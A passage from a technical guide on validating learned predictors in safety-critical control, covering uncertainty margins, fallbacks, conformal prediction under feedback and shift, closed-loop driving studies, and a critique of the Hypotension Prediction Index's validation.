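| No predictor | Always the worst case | 14.7 m |
| Fixed uncertainty | Estimate plus a margin set during design | 13.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | The estimate if its uncertainty is acceptable, otherwise the worst case | 12.6 m |
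| Adaptive supervisor | The same, but the acceptable uncertainty depends on the situation | 12.3 m |
| Safety margin selector | The lowest value with an acceptable chance of being too low | 10.6 m |
| Adaptive margin selector | The same, but the acceptable chance depends on the situation | 10.4 m |

The largest saving, about 2 m, came from giving the controller a probability distribution instead of a single estimate. The supervisor has to fall back to 1.1 whenever its estimate is too uncertain, while the selector can choose a value in between. Adapting to the situation saved only another 0.2 to 0.3 m. With a reaction time of 0.8 s, the best pattern still saved 4.3 m, but this was 13% of the gap instead of 29%.

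The patterns don't help when the estimate is too uncertain. Suppose the estimated friction is 0.9 with a σ of 0.1, and the acceptable chance of an underestimate is 1 in 100,000. The margin is then about 0.43, which gives an upper bound of 1.33. This is above the physical maximum of 1.1, so the designer might as well leave out the predictor.

These savings are probably optimistic because the simulated uncertainty estimate was always correct. Groß and colleagues assumed a distribution for the friction and calculated the uncertainty from that same distribution. A real uncertainty estimate would need checking. The team accepted an underestimate in only 1 in 100,000 cases with a driver supervising and 1 in a million without. By the 3/n rule, checking the stricter figure takes about 3 million independent cases.

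The figures are also per estimate. At ten estimates a second, 1 in a million means one underestimate about every 28 hours if errors are independent. If errors persist from one estimate to the next, underestimates may come in fewer but longer episodes, each more likely to coincide with hard braking. Groß and colleagues leave this dependence over time as an open problem. An assessor should ask for a limit per hour or per journey.

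The adaptive patterns need a further check, because a designer could divide driving into so many narrow situations that each one seems to carry little risk. ISO 26262 warns against using overly detailed situations to lower a safety goal's integrity level.

If a system has several uncertain inputs, the designer can give each one a share of the acceptable uncertainty, but part of that share goes unused when an input is more certain than usual. Combining the uncertainties first and adding a single margin to the final distance avoids this waste, although the calculation is harder.

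### When caution becomes a hazard

Wide margins can make a system useless. A robot in a crowd may stop because the margins around pedestrians block every path, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In a plant, operators may turn off a controller that always runs the reactor too cool. An assessor would see this problem as coverage well above its target, or as a system that spends much of its time in a fallback mode. Lowering z would narrow the margins but increase dangerous misses. It is better to calculate separate margins for steady running and upsets, or to improve the predictor where its intervals are widest.

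A car that stops when its predictions are uncertain can cause a collision. Suppose it stops in its lane just after a bend, and a driver approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h) can see only 80 m ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the driver needs 120 m to stop, and so hits the car at about 22 m/s (79 km/h). Warning signs of this problem include stops in live traffic lanes and a safety analysis in which standing still counts as safe on every road. The car should slow down early, leave the traffic lane if it can, and stop in the lane only if continuing is more dangerous. The maker should also limit how often it stops there unnecessarily.

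Asking a person for help too often causes alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alarms seriously. A system that makes a forecast every five minutes and asks for help unnecessarily 2% of the time makes about six needless requests a day. If a real problem occurs once a month, the operator gets about 170 needless requests for every real one. The alarm log would then show operators acknowledging requests within seconds and doing nothing. To reduce needless requests, the designer can make the system wait for two uncertain forecasts in a row before asking, but only if a five-minute delay is safe. If the danger develops faster than a person can respond, the system should act on its own and then tell the person what it did.

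### Switching back and forth

A system can also alternate rapidly between the learned controller and the fallback. Suppose the reactor switches to full cooling when the upper value of its forecast exceeds 180 °C, and switches back as soon as it falls to 179.9 °C. The learned controller then heats the reactor, and within minutes the fallback takes over again. This repeated switching wears out valves and can make the temperature unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

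The log would show many switches close together. The remedy is to make the condition for switching back stricter than the one for switching away, for example by waiting until the upper value falls below 175 °C. Phan and colleagues use this method for their rover. For a simulated artificial pancreas, they simulate the learned controller for several steps and return control to it only if it would not trigger another switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time so the system can settle.

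A longer wait makes the system less useful, and with an insulin pump it could harm the patient if the fallback delivers too little insulin. The designer should base the waiting time on how quickly the process responds, and check that the fallback is safe for at least that long.

Safety filters have a similar problem, called chattering, in which the command jumps between values near the limit. An assessor can find it by comparing the commands before and after the filter.

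### Fallbacks that need the failed sensor

A fallback gives little protection if it relies on the same faulty measurement as the learned controller. Phan and colleagues assume that both of their controllers know the full state of the system. If the reactor's only thermometer reads 10 °C too low, it shows 170 °C when the reactor is at 180 °C, and the safety filter lets the reactor heat up by another 1 °C a minute. A decision module using that reading would not switch to the fallback. Even if the fallback did take over, it would bring the reactor to the wrong temperature.

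Plant standards require independent protection layers to guard against shared failures, and the same reasoning applies to a car or a pump. An assessor should list the sensors, power supplies and software that the predictor, decision module and fallback each use. If anything on all three lists fails, it could disable the control and its protection together.

The best remedy is a separate sensor for the decision module and the fallback. Another option is a fallback that needs no measurement, such as full cooling or a preset insulin rate, although the system must still detect when to switch to it. Engineers should test this by disturbing one sensor at a time while the system runs. The tests should include slow drift and freezing at a plausible value, because both are harder to detect than a lost signal.

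## Testing the predictor inside the loop it drives

Disturbing a sensor tests how a system handles an outside fault, but the actions a predictor drives can also make its predictions less reliable. Suppose a car slows down because its predictor is uncertain about what a person at the curb will do, and the person sees it slowing and decides to cross. Engineers may have calibrated the predictor on recordings of drivers who kept their speed, which would include few people reacting to a slowing car. A 90% prediction interval can cover 90% of outcomes in those recordings but far fewer once the car acts on its predictions.

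### How calibration gets lost in use

Conditions can change for reasons unrelated to the predictor, such as a new feedstock or an icy road. In the earlier plant example, coverage was 92% in steady running and 52% in upsets. If a new feedstock raised the share of upsets from 5% to 20%, average coverage would fall from 90% to 84%.

Errors can also persist from one step to the next. Suppose a prediction interval has 90% coverage on average, but after one miss the chance of another is 80%. Misses then come in runs of five on average. Five misses in a row usually do more harm than five separate ones, because the process has no time to recover in between.

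The predictor's outputs affect its later inputs through the process, and this feedback is harder to foresee. Suppose a soft sensor reads slightly low when a reactor is hot. The controller then adds heat, which moves the reactor further from the conditions in the training data and increases the soft sensor's error. Feedback can also help. For example, a car that slows down when its predictor's uncertainty is high has more time to respond and encounters fewer difficult situations. Because the controller influences which cases occur, coverage measured with one controller may not predict coverage with another.

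### Where exchangeability breaks

The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the same cases is equally probable. A controller can make some orders more probable than others. Suppose a patient's glucose in each period of a few hours is equally likely to be high (H) or normal (N), regardless of the period before. The orders HN and NH then each have a probability of 0.25. Suppose a pump then acts on a forecast to lower high glucose, so that N follows H 90% of the time, while H and N remain equally likely after N. The probability of HN rises to 0.45, and that of NH stays at 0.25.

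P(H, then N) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

P(N, then H) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If we know that one period was high and the other normal, but not which came first, the chance that the later one was normal is now 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 64%. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each past error the same weight, as if that chance were still 50%.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, give the general formula. Let f be the probability of seeing n + 1 cases in a particular order. For someone who knows the cases but not their order, the chance that case i came last is

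(sum of f over all orders with case i last) / (sum of f over all orders).

If the cases are exchangeable, f is the same for every order, so each case has the same chance, 1/(n + 1). In a feedback loop, the distribution of each new input depends on the earlier cases, so f changes with the order and the chances are unequal.

Their practical methods still assume that the outcome for a given input follows the same distribution as before. A control loop can break this assumption too. If a pedestrian's decision depends on the car's speed but the predictor doesn't receive that speed, the same input can lead to different outcomes under a new controller. Adding the car's planned action to the inputs helps, but the training data must then contain a wide enough range of actions.

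### What happened when predictors drove

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that feedback matters. It tested eight predictors, from a rule that every road user keeps a constant speed to large neural networks. Each predictor guided a simulated car through 50 scenarios with each of two planners, a simple one that ignored uncertainty and one that allowed for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. The driving score combined how rarely the car came within 1 m of another road user, how fast it went and how smoothly it drove.

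Tran and colleagues measured each predictor's average position error on recordings from the simulator and again while the predictor was driving. Error on the recordings had no significant correlation with the driving score, while error during driving correlated with it much more strongly. Because the recordings came from the same simulator, a change of city or sensor can't explain the difference. They attribute 77.0% of the mismatch with the simple planner, and 70.3% with the other planner, to the fact that the recordings don't respond to the car.

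These percentages measure changes in a correlation coefficient, so they need not add up to 100%. With the simple planner, letting predictors offer several possible paths accounts for 70% by the same measure, so the two add up to more than 100%. The figures imply that error while driving correlates with the driving score at about −0.77 for the first planner and −0.51 for the second. With eight predictors, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 95% level, so the evidence of a link is weak for the second planner. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a car that drives badly may get into situations that are harder to predict.

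Computing time also affected the scores. When the simulation ran in real time, the constant-speed rule scored 0.753, and a neural network that took ten times as long to run scored 0.644. With about 30 times as much computing time, the network scored 0.766 and the rule 0.761. A closed-loop test should therefore run in real time on the hardware that will go into the car.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) examined how much accuracy predictors lose when they are used for driving instead of being tested on recordings. They trained predictors on four collections of recorded traffic and tested them on new recordings from the same collections, on a fifth, unfamiliar collection, and during 50 simulated drives based on difficult scenes from the fifth. Each predictor offered six possible paths, and the error is the average distance in meters between the best of these and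 the true path. The simulated drives used either a simple planner, which considered only the most likely path, or a contingency planner, which prepared for several.

| Predictor | Error, familiar recordings | Error, unfamiliar recordings | Error while driving | Score and collisions, simple planner | Score and collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.654, 14% | 0.837, 6% |
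| MTR | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.697, 12% | 0.818, 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.697, 16% | 0.850, 2% |
| Kinematic rules | 2.23 | 1.85 | 1.52 | 0.697, 18% | 0.748, 4% |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.746, 12% | 0.881, 2% |

Wayformer's error rose by 14% on the unfamiliar recordings and by 74% in the simulated drives, so good results on an unfamiliar dataset were a poor guide to accuracy in use. But the scenes in these drives were harder than average, which may explain most of the 74% rise. Other road users also followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. The result is therefore weaker evidence about feedback than Tran and colleagues' experiment.

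The kinematic rules extrapolate a vehicle's current motion with small changes in steering or speed. With the simple planner, they tied with MTR and MTR-Mini for the best score among the real predictors despite much larger errors, but they also had the most collisions. With the contingency planner, they came last. Eighteen percent of 50 scenes is only nine collisions, against six for perfect prediction, so small differences in the table may be chance. No improvement to the predictor would have prevented the six collisions that occurred with perfect prediction.

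The two studies differ on how much the steadiness of predictions matters for driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that the least steady predictors did badly with the simple planner because their predictions jumped between paths. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between steadiness and driving performance with either of their planners. A team should measure this link with its own planner instead of relying on either result.

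Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, tested two end-to-end driving models on highway work zones. On daytime recordings, VAD-Tiny's planned path was on average 0.62 m from the recorded driver's path, compared with 0.74 m for UniAD-Tiny. In a single closed-loop simulation run over 85 routes, their driving scores were 0.65 and 0.63, too close to rank them. UniAD-Tiny completed more of its routes, but VAD-Tiny broke fewer rules. This trade-off could not appear in the recordings, where the car's progress is fixed. The recorded and simulated results aren't exactly comparable, because the versions tested in the simulator were trained only on simulated data.

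All three studies measured accuracy or driving quality, but none tested whether prediction intervals kept their coverage in the loop. A rough calculation suggests that coverage might fall. If errors were normally distributed and all grew in the same proportion as Wayformer's, from 0.50 to 0.87 m, an interval with 90% coverage on the familiar recordings would cover about 66% of cases during driving. Direct evidence on coverage comes mainly from tests of methods for correcting the intervals, and most of those tests are small simulations.

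### Reweighting old errors

If engineers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can give each old error a new weight:

weight = probability of this input in use / its probability in the old data.

Suppose upsets rise from 5% to 20% of cases. Each old error from an upset then gets a weight of 4, and each one from steady running gets a weight of 0.84. The interval's width is calculated from the weighted errors.

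Reweighting works only if errors for a given input are distributed as before and the old data include every kind of case that occurs in use. If a new controller runs a reactor hotter than anyone ran it before, there are no old errors from those temperatures to reweight. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, so that 99 old errors, five of them from upsets, are about as informative as 67 equally weighted ones. The guarantee is still an average over the new mix of cases, so coverage in upsets can remain low.

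Feedback makes the weights much harder to calculate, because the exact method adds up probabilities over every possible order of the cases, and twenty cases have about 2.4 billion billion orders. Prinster and colleagues derived faster versions and tested them on simulated protein design and on active learning, in which a model chooses the data it will learn from next. The intervals kept their coverage where existing methods failed. In those tasks the algorithm chooses its next input, so the probability of each choice is known. For a car, engineers would have to estimate the weights from probabilities such as the chance that braking will make a cyclist pull out, and errors in those estimates would weaken the guarantee.

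### Widening the interval for a limited shift

Engineers who don't know how conditions will change may still be able to limit the size of the change. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use a limit ε on the statistical distance between old and new conditions. With one common measure, total variation distance, ε is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For a permitted miss rate δ, the method takes the error at roughly the level

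1 − δ + ε

in the ranked list of old errors, instead of 1 − δ. With a 10% miss rate and ε = 0.05, the engineer uses the 95th percentile instead of the 90th. Once ε reaches δ, the interval is infinite.

The team tried this on a simulated F-16 flight. They added random noise to the aircraft's height, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the old data and 3.5 feet in the new. The target was 80% coverage, and ε was 0.142. The corrected method met the target, but the uncorrected one fell short. A second, more cautious pair of methods met the target even without the correction, because their margins were wider than necessary. Nothing in the example responded to the predictions, so it tests the methods under changed noise but not under feedback.

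Even a small shift in conditions can require a much wider interval. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, a robot arm picked up a box from a random place in a 20 cm square, and the new conditions moved the square 1 cm along each axis. The total variation distance between the old and new starting positions is about 0.10. Allowing for that would turn a 90% interval into one based on almost the largest old error, and for a permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000 the interval would be infinite. The distance between the prediction errors can be much smaller than the distance between the starting positions, so Zhao and colleagues estimated it from the errors, using 800 runs from each set of conditions. But engineers with 800 runs from the new conditions could often calibrate directly on those runs. Widening the interval makes more sense when they can bound the shift in some other way, or want a margin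 for further changes.

### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference needs no knowledge of the shift. It widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, give the update rule as

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used to size the interval at step t, λ scales the adjustment, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which widens the next interval. A success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

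Whatever the data do, the share of misses over T steps satisfies

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(Tλ).

Starting from α₁ = 0.05, the share of misses after 10,000 steps is between about 4% and 6%. The bound on the deviation is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 96 points after 100 steps, which is too loose to be useful. The guarantee also holds when predictions affect later data, because it doesn't depend on where the data come from.

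The guarantee limits only the average miss rate over time. A 5% miss rate over 10,000 steps allows 500 misses, and all 500 could occur consecutively during one upset. At one step a minute, the controller would then work with wrong intervals for more than eight hours, which may be the only hours when the intervals matter.

The update rule can cut such a run short. With λ = 0.01 and αₜ at 0.05, six misses in a row push αₜ below zero, and the interval becomes infinite. It then can't miss, but a controller that has to keep the whole interval within a limit has no acceptable action left and must use its fallback. Capping the width avoids this but loses the guarantee, and the run of misses can continue. A smaller λ makes the intervals steadier but slower to respond. With λ = 0.0001, it would take more than 500 misses in a row to push αₜ below zero. Long quiet periods can also leave the interval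 too narrow at the start of an upset. If αₜ has drifted up to 0.3, it takes 32 misses in a row at λ = 0.01 instead of six.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that adjusts the width directly and limits misses in every stretch of W steps. If each adjustment is scaled to a tenth of the largest possible error, the share of misses is at most α + 11/W. For a 10% target, that allows 21 misses in any 100 steps and at most 12 in a row. This guarantee is much stronger for a slow plant than for a car that makes ten predictions a second, where 12 misses last 1.2 s, nearly five times the 0.25 s limit on late predictions calculated earlier.

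Both versions also need the true value soon after each prediction. A forecast of where a pedestrian will be in 3 s can't be checked until 3 s later, and by then the car has made 30 more forecasts. The distillation column waits 45 minutes for a butane result. In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with the delay inside model predictive control by comparing each new measurement with the forecasts made for it one or more steps earlier, though they still have to wait for the measurement.

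### Adaptive intervals in simulated control

Huang and colleagues tested their version on a simulated highway with 50 other cars. They trained a fast driving policy, a cautious one and a predictor of the distance to the nearest car, all at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s. They then allowed speeds of up to 40 m/s. The fast policy averaged 35.1 m/s and lasted 19.4 s before a collision or the 40 s time limit. A system that switched to the cautious policy when the predicted distance or its uncertainty crossed a threshold lasted 37.8 s but averaged only 23.9 m/s.

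Much of the safety gain probably came from driving at familiar speeds. That is a legitimate use of an uncertainty estimate, and the guarantee for the whole system depends on it, because it assumes that the cautious policy eventually brings the car to conditions where misses are rarer than the target. An icy bend might offer no such conditions. The adaptive intervals also helped, because the system drove faster than versions with other uncertainty estimates at the same collision frequency. Using a learned policy to set the response from the interval's width worked less well than the simple switch, at 25.0 s.

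Huriot and colleagues applied adaptive conformal inference to a safety filter. A learned model scores how safe the next action is. If the score minus a margin is too low, the filter switches to the model's safest policy. After each step, the filter compares the score with an updated one and enlarges the margin if the first score was too high. In two simulated driving tasks, this filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

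This result supports adaptive margins over fixed ones, but its guarantee is limited because the updated score comes from the same learned model. The filter therefore checks only whether the model's scores are consistent from one step to the next. If the model fails to recognize an obstacle, both scores may be high and the margin stays small. The backup policy also comes from the model, and nobody has shown that it is safe. An assessor should ask for the rate of real collisions or limit violations alongside the rate of misses.

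### Limiting how far a new controller departs from an old one

The repairs so far adjust the interval to suit whatever the controller does. Conformal policy control instead adjusts the controller. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from an old policy with an acceptable risk and a new one that performs better but may be unsafe. They limit how much more often the new policy may choose an action than the old policy did:

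allowed probability ∝ min(new probability, β × old probability).

Suppose the old policy for a reactor chooses a cool setting 90% of the time and a hot one 10%, and the new policy chooses the hot one 80% of the time. With β = 2, the hot setting's probability is capped at twice its old value, which is 20%. The cool setting's probability stays at 20%, and rescaling raises both to 50%. If the cool setting breaks a temperature limit in 0.5% of cases and the hot one in 5%, the new policy would break it in 4.1% of cases and the limited policy in 2.75%. An operator who tolerates violations in 3% of cases could use the limited policy.

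In practice the violation rates are unknown. The method estimates them by reweighting data from earlier policies, adds an allowance for the worst possible outcome of the next case, and raises β for as long as the estimate stays within the tolerance. Unlike testing several policies and picking one that looks safe, this accounts for the chance that the chosen policy looked safe by luck. The guarantee limits the average risk to the tolerance plus a term that grows with how much changing one data point could change β.

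The method's assumptions are hard to meet in a physical loop. The old policy must already be safe enough, and the engineers must know the probability with which each policy chooses each action. Most plant controllers always choose the same action in the same situation, so engineers would have to add randomness. Most importantly, the distribution of situations must stay the same. Running a reactor hotter changes its situation a minute later, and the method doesn't account for that unless a whole run counts as one case. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning and the design of molecule-like sequences, but not on a physical control loop. It kept violations to the chosen level in those tests, whereas without it more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon broke the rules.

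A guarantee on average risk also allows some plants to have a much higher risk than others. An average of 1% could mean 0.5% at nine plants and 5.5% at the tenth. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that aims to keep the risk below the tolerance with a chosen probability in each round. It estimates the risk of every candidate policy, adds a margin for the largest likely underestimate among them, and uses a known safe policy if no candidate meets the tolerance. In simulated cancer diagnosis, investment and question answering, it kept the risk within the tolerance at least as often as intended.

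The stronger guarantee holds only in the limit as the amount of data grows. The diagnosis experiment began with 50 cases and added 20 per round. The theory gives no firm bound for such early rounds, when a new controller is least familiar, although the measured results were good. Guo and colleagues' method also needs a finite list of candidates and a distribution of situations that does not change, so the main obstacle to using it in a plant or a car remains.

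### An order for the tests

Even with these repairs, the predictor needs to be tested in the loop. It is safest to increase its influence gradually, so that testers can find faults at each stage before those faults can do more harm.

| Stage | In control | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Past driver, clinician or controller | Large errors, poor coverage in known groups | Effects of acting on the prediction |
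| Simulation with reacting agents | New controller, in software | Feedback, runs of misses, slow computing | Behavior missing from the simulator |
| Silent running | Existing controller or person | Real sensor faults, delays, changed conditions | Effects of acting on the prediction |
| Supervised use | New controller, with limits and a person ready | Feedback in the real process | Very rare failures |

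When engineers test a predictor on recorded data, they should keep each journey, patient or production run whole and measure the longest streak of misses as well as the average. Good results show only that the predictor works on cases produced by someone else's decisions, but if it fails, engineers don't need to run a more expensive test.

In simulation, people and processes must respond to the controller. If they follow a recording, a driver behind the car won't brake when the car does, and a pedestrian won't change course. To measure feedback, engineers can start each scenario twice, once with the old controller and once with the new one, and compare the predictor's coverage. If coverage is 90% under the old controller and 75% under the new one, the new controller's actions have probably led to cases that are harder to predict.

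A simulator can differ from reality in at least two ways. First, simulated people may behave differently from real ones, a gap that Tran and colleagues acknowledge remains in their experiment. If a simulated pedestrian always steps back, for example, the test may not reveal that a prediction came too late. Second, simulated sensor data may be too clean. When Xie and colleagues trained their two models only in simulation and tested them on real recordings, the average error was 7.6 to 9.3 m, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 m after training on real data. Adding simulated data to the real data reduced the rate at which planned paths hit an obstacle by 18% to 45%. A simulator can therefore be useful for training and for finding faults even if it isn't accurate enough to measure a failure rate.

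The distance ε used for widening intervals gives a way to express this. If the simulator and the road differ by at most ε in total variation, the real failure rate is at most

simulated failure rate + ε.

Even a million simulated encounters without a failure can't show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 unless ε is below 0.0001, and no ordinary comparison with road data could establish that. Engineers can still vary the uncertain parts of the simulator, such as how often pedestrians step back or how fast a catalyst ages, and report the worst plausible result. If a small change in one of these settings turns a pass into a fail, they need real data on that setting before going further.

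During silent running, the predictor receives live data, but nothing acts on its output. In a hospital or plant, staff shouldn't see the output either, because a person who acts on a forecast can change the outcome. The software should record what the new controller would have done. If it agrees with the existing controller in 98% of steps, the measured outcomes give little evidence about the other 2%, where using the new controller would have made a difference. Engineers should examine those steps individually and rerun them in the simulator. Because this is the predictor's first use with real sensors, it is also a good time to check the simulator by comparing the size and persistence of the predictor's errors in simulation and on live data.

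During supervised use, the new controller should start with narrow limits, for example staying within 2 °C of the temperature the old controller would choose, with every independent safeguard active. Supervision can hide failures, as it did during the advisory stage at ENEOS. If an operator steps in ten times and no accident is recorded, some of those ten cases might still have become accidents without the intervention. Engineers should reconstruct each intervention in the simulator and count it as a failure if they can't show that the controller would have recovered.

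Giving the controller more freedom can move the process into new conditions, so engineers need to check coverage again each time. Recalibrating the intervals on the new data helps, but the controller then responds to the new intervals and produces different cases. Engineers may have to recalibrate several times before the intervals and the cases settle down. They should then freeze the predictor, the intervals and the controller together and test them on new runs that weren't used in the adjustments. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent runs without a dangerous miss would put an upper bound of about 1% on the proportion of runs with such a miss, however many predictions each run contains.

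## Validating a predictor whose warnings change treatment

The Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial score that warns surgical staff when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low. If staff respond with treatment that prevents the fall, a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Researchers have also found a more basic fault in how the developers chose the cases for training and testing the index.

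### What the monitor does

The developers defined hypotension as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Patients who spend longer below that level have more organ injuries and deaths, but *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care* (Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London, 2022) points out that nobody knows whether the low pressure causes this harm.

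The monitor calculates 23 features from each 20 seconds of the pressure waveform, which originally came from a catheter in an artery. Edwards Lifesciences, which developed the index, chose these features from thousands of candidates and keeps the details secret. Logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines the features into a score from 0 to 100. An alarm sounds at 85. If the score stays that high for 40 seconds, the monitor displays a prompt to consider treatment.

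The early results were excellent. According to the review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the original study reported 92% sensitivity and 92% specificity five minutes ahead, and 88% sensitivity and 87% specificity fifteen minutes ahead. Sensitivity is the share of hypotensive events that the index predicted, and specificity is the share of other cases in which it gave no warning. The FDA authorized the index in March 2018 as an "adjunctive" indicator, to be used alongside other information. In the filing described in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software*, specificity was above 99% in both test databases, which covered 52 and 204 patients, and at least 98% of the warnings were correct. The device maker BD now sells the index and advertises up to 15 minutes' warning in *Acumen Hypotension Prediction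 Index™ Software*.

### How the choice of cases raised the accuracy

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, noticed that at one threshold the index seemed to catch more than 60% of hypotensive events with almost no false alarms. That is implausible in surgery, where blood loss or a drug can lower the pressure at short notice. They traced the result to the way the developers had picked their cases:

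1. For each hypotensive event, the developers took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was at that time.
2. For comparison, they found 30-minute periods in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg throughout, and took the reading in the middle.
3. Every comparison reading was therefore above 75, so any reading below 75 in the data came before hypotension.

The comparison cases could not include a patient whose pressure was 70 mmHg and then recovered to 80. A model could therefore avoid all false alarms by warning only when the current pressure was below 75.

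For example, suppose hypotension follows 100 of 1,000 readings, and a simple rule gives a warning whenever the current pressure is below 75 mmHg. The selection then removes the 270 readings below 75 mmHg that were not followed by hypotension.

| | All readings | After the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then hypotension | 70 | 70 |
| No warning, then hypotension | 30 | 30 |
| Warning, no hypotension | 270 | 0 |
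| No warning, no hypotension | 630 | 630 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Specificity | 70% | 100% |
| Warnings that were right | 21% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 96% |

The rule is the same and misses the same 30 events, but its overall accuracy has risen from 70% to 96%.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen produced the same effect in a simulation. They measured it with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case before hypotension gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen comparison case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The selection raised the AUC of current blood pressure as a predictor from 0.75 to 0.93. Wijeysundera and colleagues cite a study of real patients in which a similar selection raised the AUC of another simple pressure rule from 0.69 to 0.88.

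The selection probably also damaged the model. A warning at a pressure below 75 mmHg was always right in the training data, so in that range the other features could only make the predictions worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore suspect that the index learned to rely almost entirely on current pressure, but they could not check this because the formula is secret.

Even with fairer comparison cases, researchers who pick the events first and the comparison cases second decide how common hypotension is in their data. This strongly affects the share of warnings that are right, which was 93.2% in the original study and 12.6% in a later one that used a higher threshold. An anesthetist can't use either figure to judge how often to believe the alarm. To measure that, researchers have to follow every alarm forward in time and count how many come before hypotension.

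### Comparing the index with current blood pressure

A complex predictor should have to beat the best simple rule users could apply with information they already have. The original study compared the index with the recent change in pressure. This is a weak comparison, because the change alone doesn't distinguish a fall from 100 to 90 mmHg from a much more worrying fall from 80 to 70.

*Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) used a better comparison in 100 surgical patients. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, the AUC was 0.89 for the index, 0.88 for current pressure, 0.85 for a straight-line forecast from recent pressures and 0.66 for the change in pressure. A pressure alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time. An alarm set at 72 mmHg predicted hypotension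 about as well as the index, with 33% of its warnings correct compared with 32% of the index's.

The 97% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two alarms that are each silent 90% of the time must agree at least 80% of the time. The nearly equal prediction results are more convincing.

*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) covers 91 patients who had 448 hypotensive events. A warning counted as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

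| Alarm | Warnings that were right | Average warning time | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more | 31% | 2.4 min | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or more for 40 s | 56% | 2.6 min | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 27% | 2.2 min | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg for 40 s | 50% | Same as the index with a 40 s delay | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from waiting 40 seconds, which filters out brief dips, and a plain pressure alarm improved nearly as much with the same delay. The index still had a slightly higher share of correct warnings. Rellum and colleagues note that current monitors do not offer the delayed pressure alarm and that it would need its own clinical trials. On average, the index warned less than three minutes ahead, much less than the advertised maximum of 15, although their strict definition shortens this time by ignoring earlier warnings that had switched off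 again.

### The developers' reply

In *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (2024), Davies, Sessler and colleagues answered the criticism with data from 2,022 patients. Five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards, and several others had received fees from the company. When the team followed every reading forward, the AUC for hypotension within five minutes fell from 0.957 to 0.923 in patients with an arterial catheter. They concluded that the index remains accurate however it is tested.

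That is a fair answer to the claim that the selection created most of the accuracy, but it doesn't show that the index is better than current pressure, which had an AUC of 0.932 in the same analysis. An earlier study, also led by Davies, had put the index well ahead, at 0.926 against 0.807. According to Enevoldsen and Vistisen, that study was the only one of eight later validation studies to compare the two.

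Davies and colleagues give several reasons for still preferring the index:

- **It is not a copy of the pressure.** Mean pressure is not one of the 23 features, and at 75 mmHg the index can be anywhere from 7 to 98. This shows that the two numbers differ, but the difference is useful only if it improves the predictions.
- **Any slowly changing measurement predicts itself.** Current heart rate, for example, predicts a heart rate below 60 ten minutes later with an AUC of 0.97. This is a good reason to compare every new predictor with the current value, because a high AUC alone proves little.
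- **A threshold of 72 would cause too much treatment.** Only 18% of readings at 72 mmHg led to hypotension within 15 minutes. But 72 is the mildest pressure at which such an alarm would sound, and readings of 66 or 67 would raise the average. Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues (2025), in *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, point out that in the same data fewer than 30% of the index's own alarms were right five minutes ahead.
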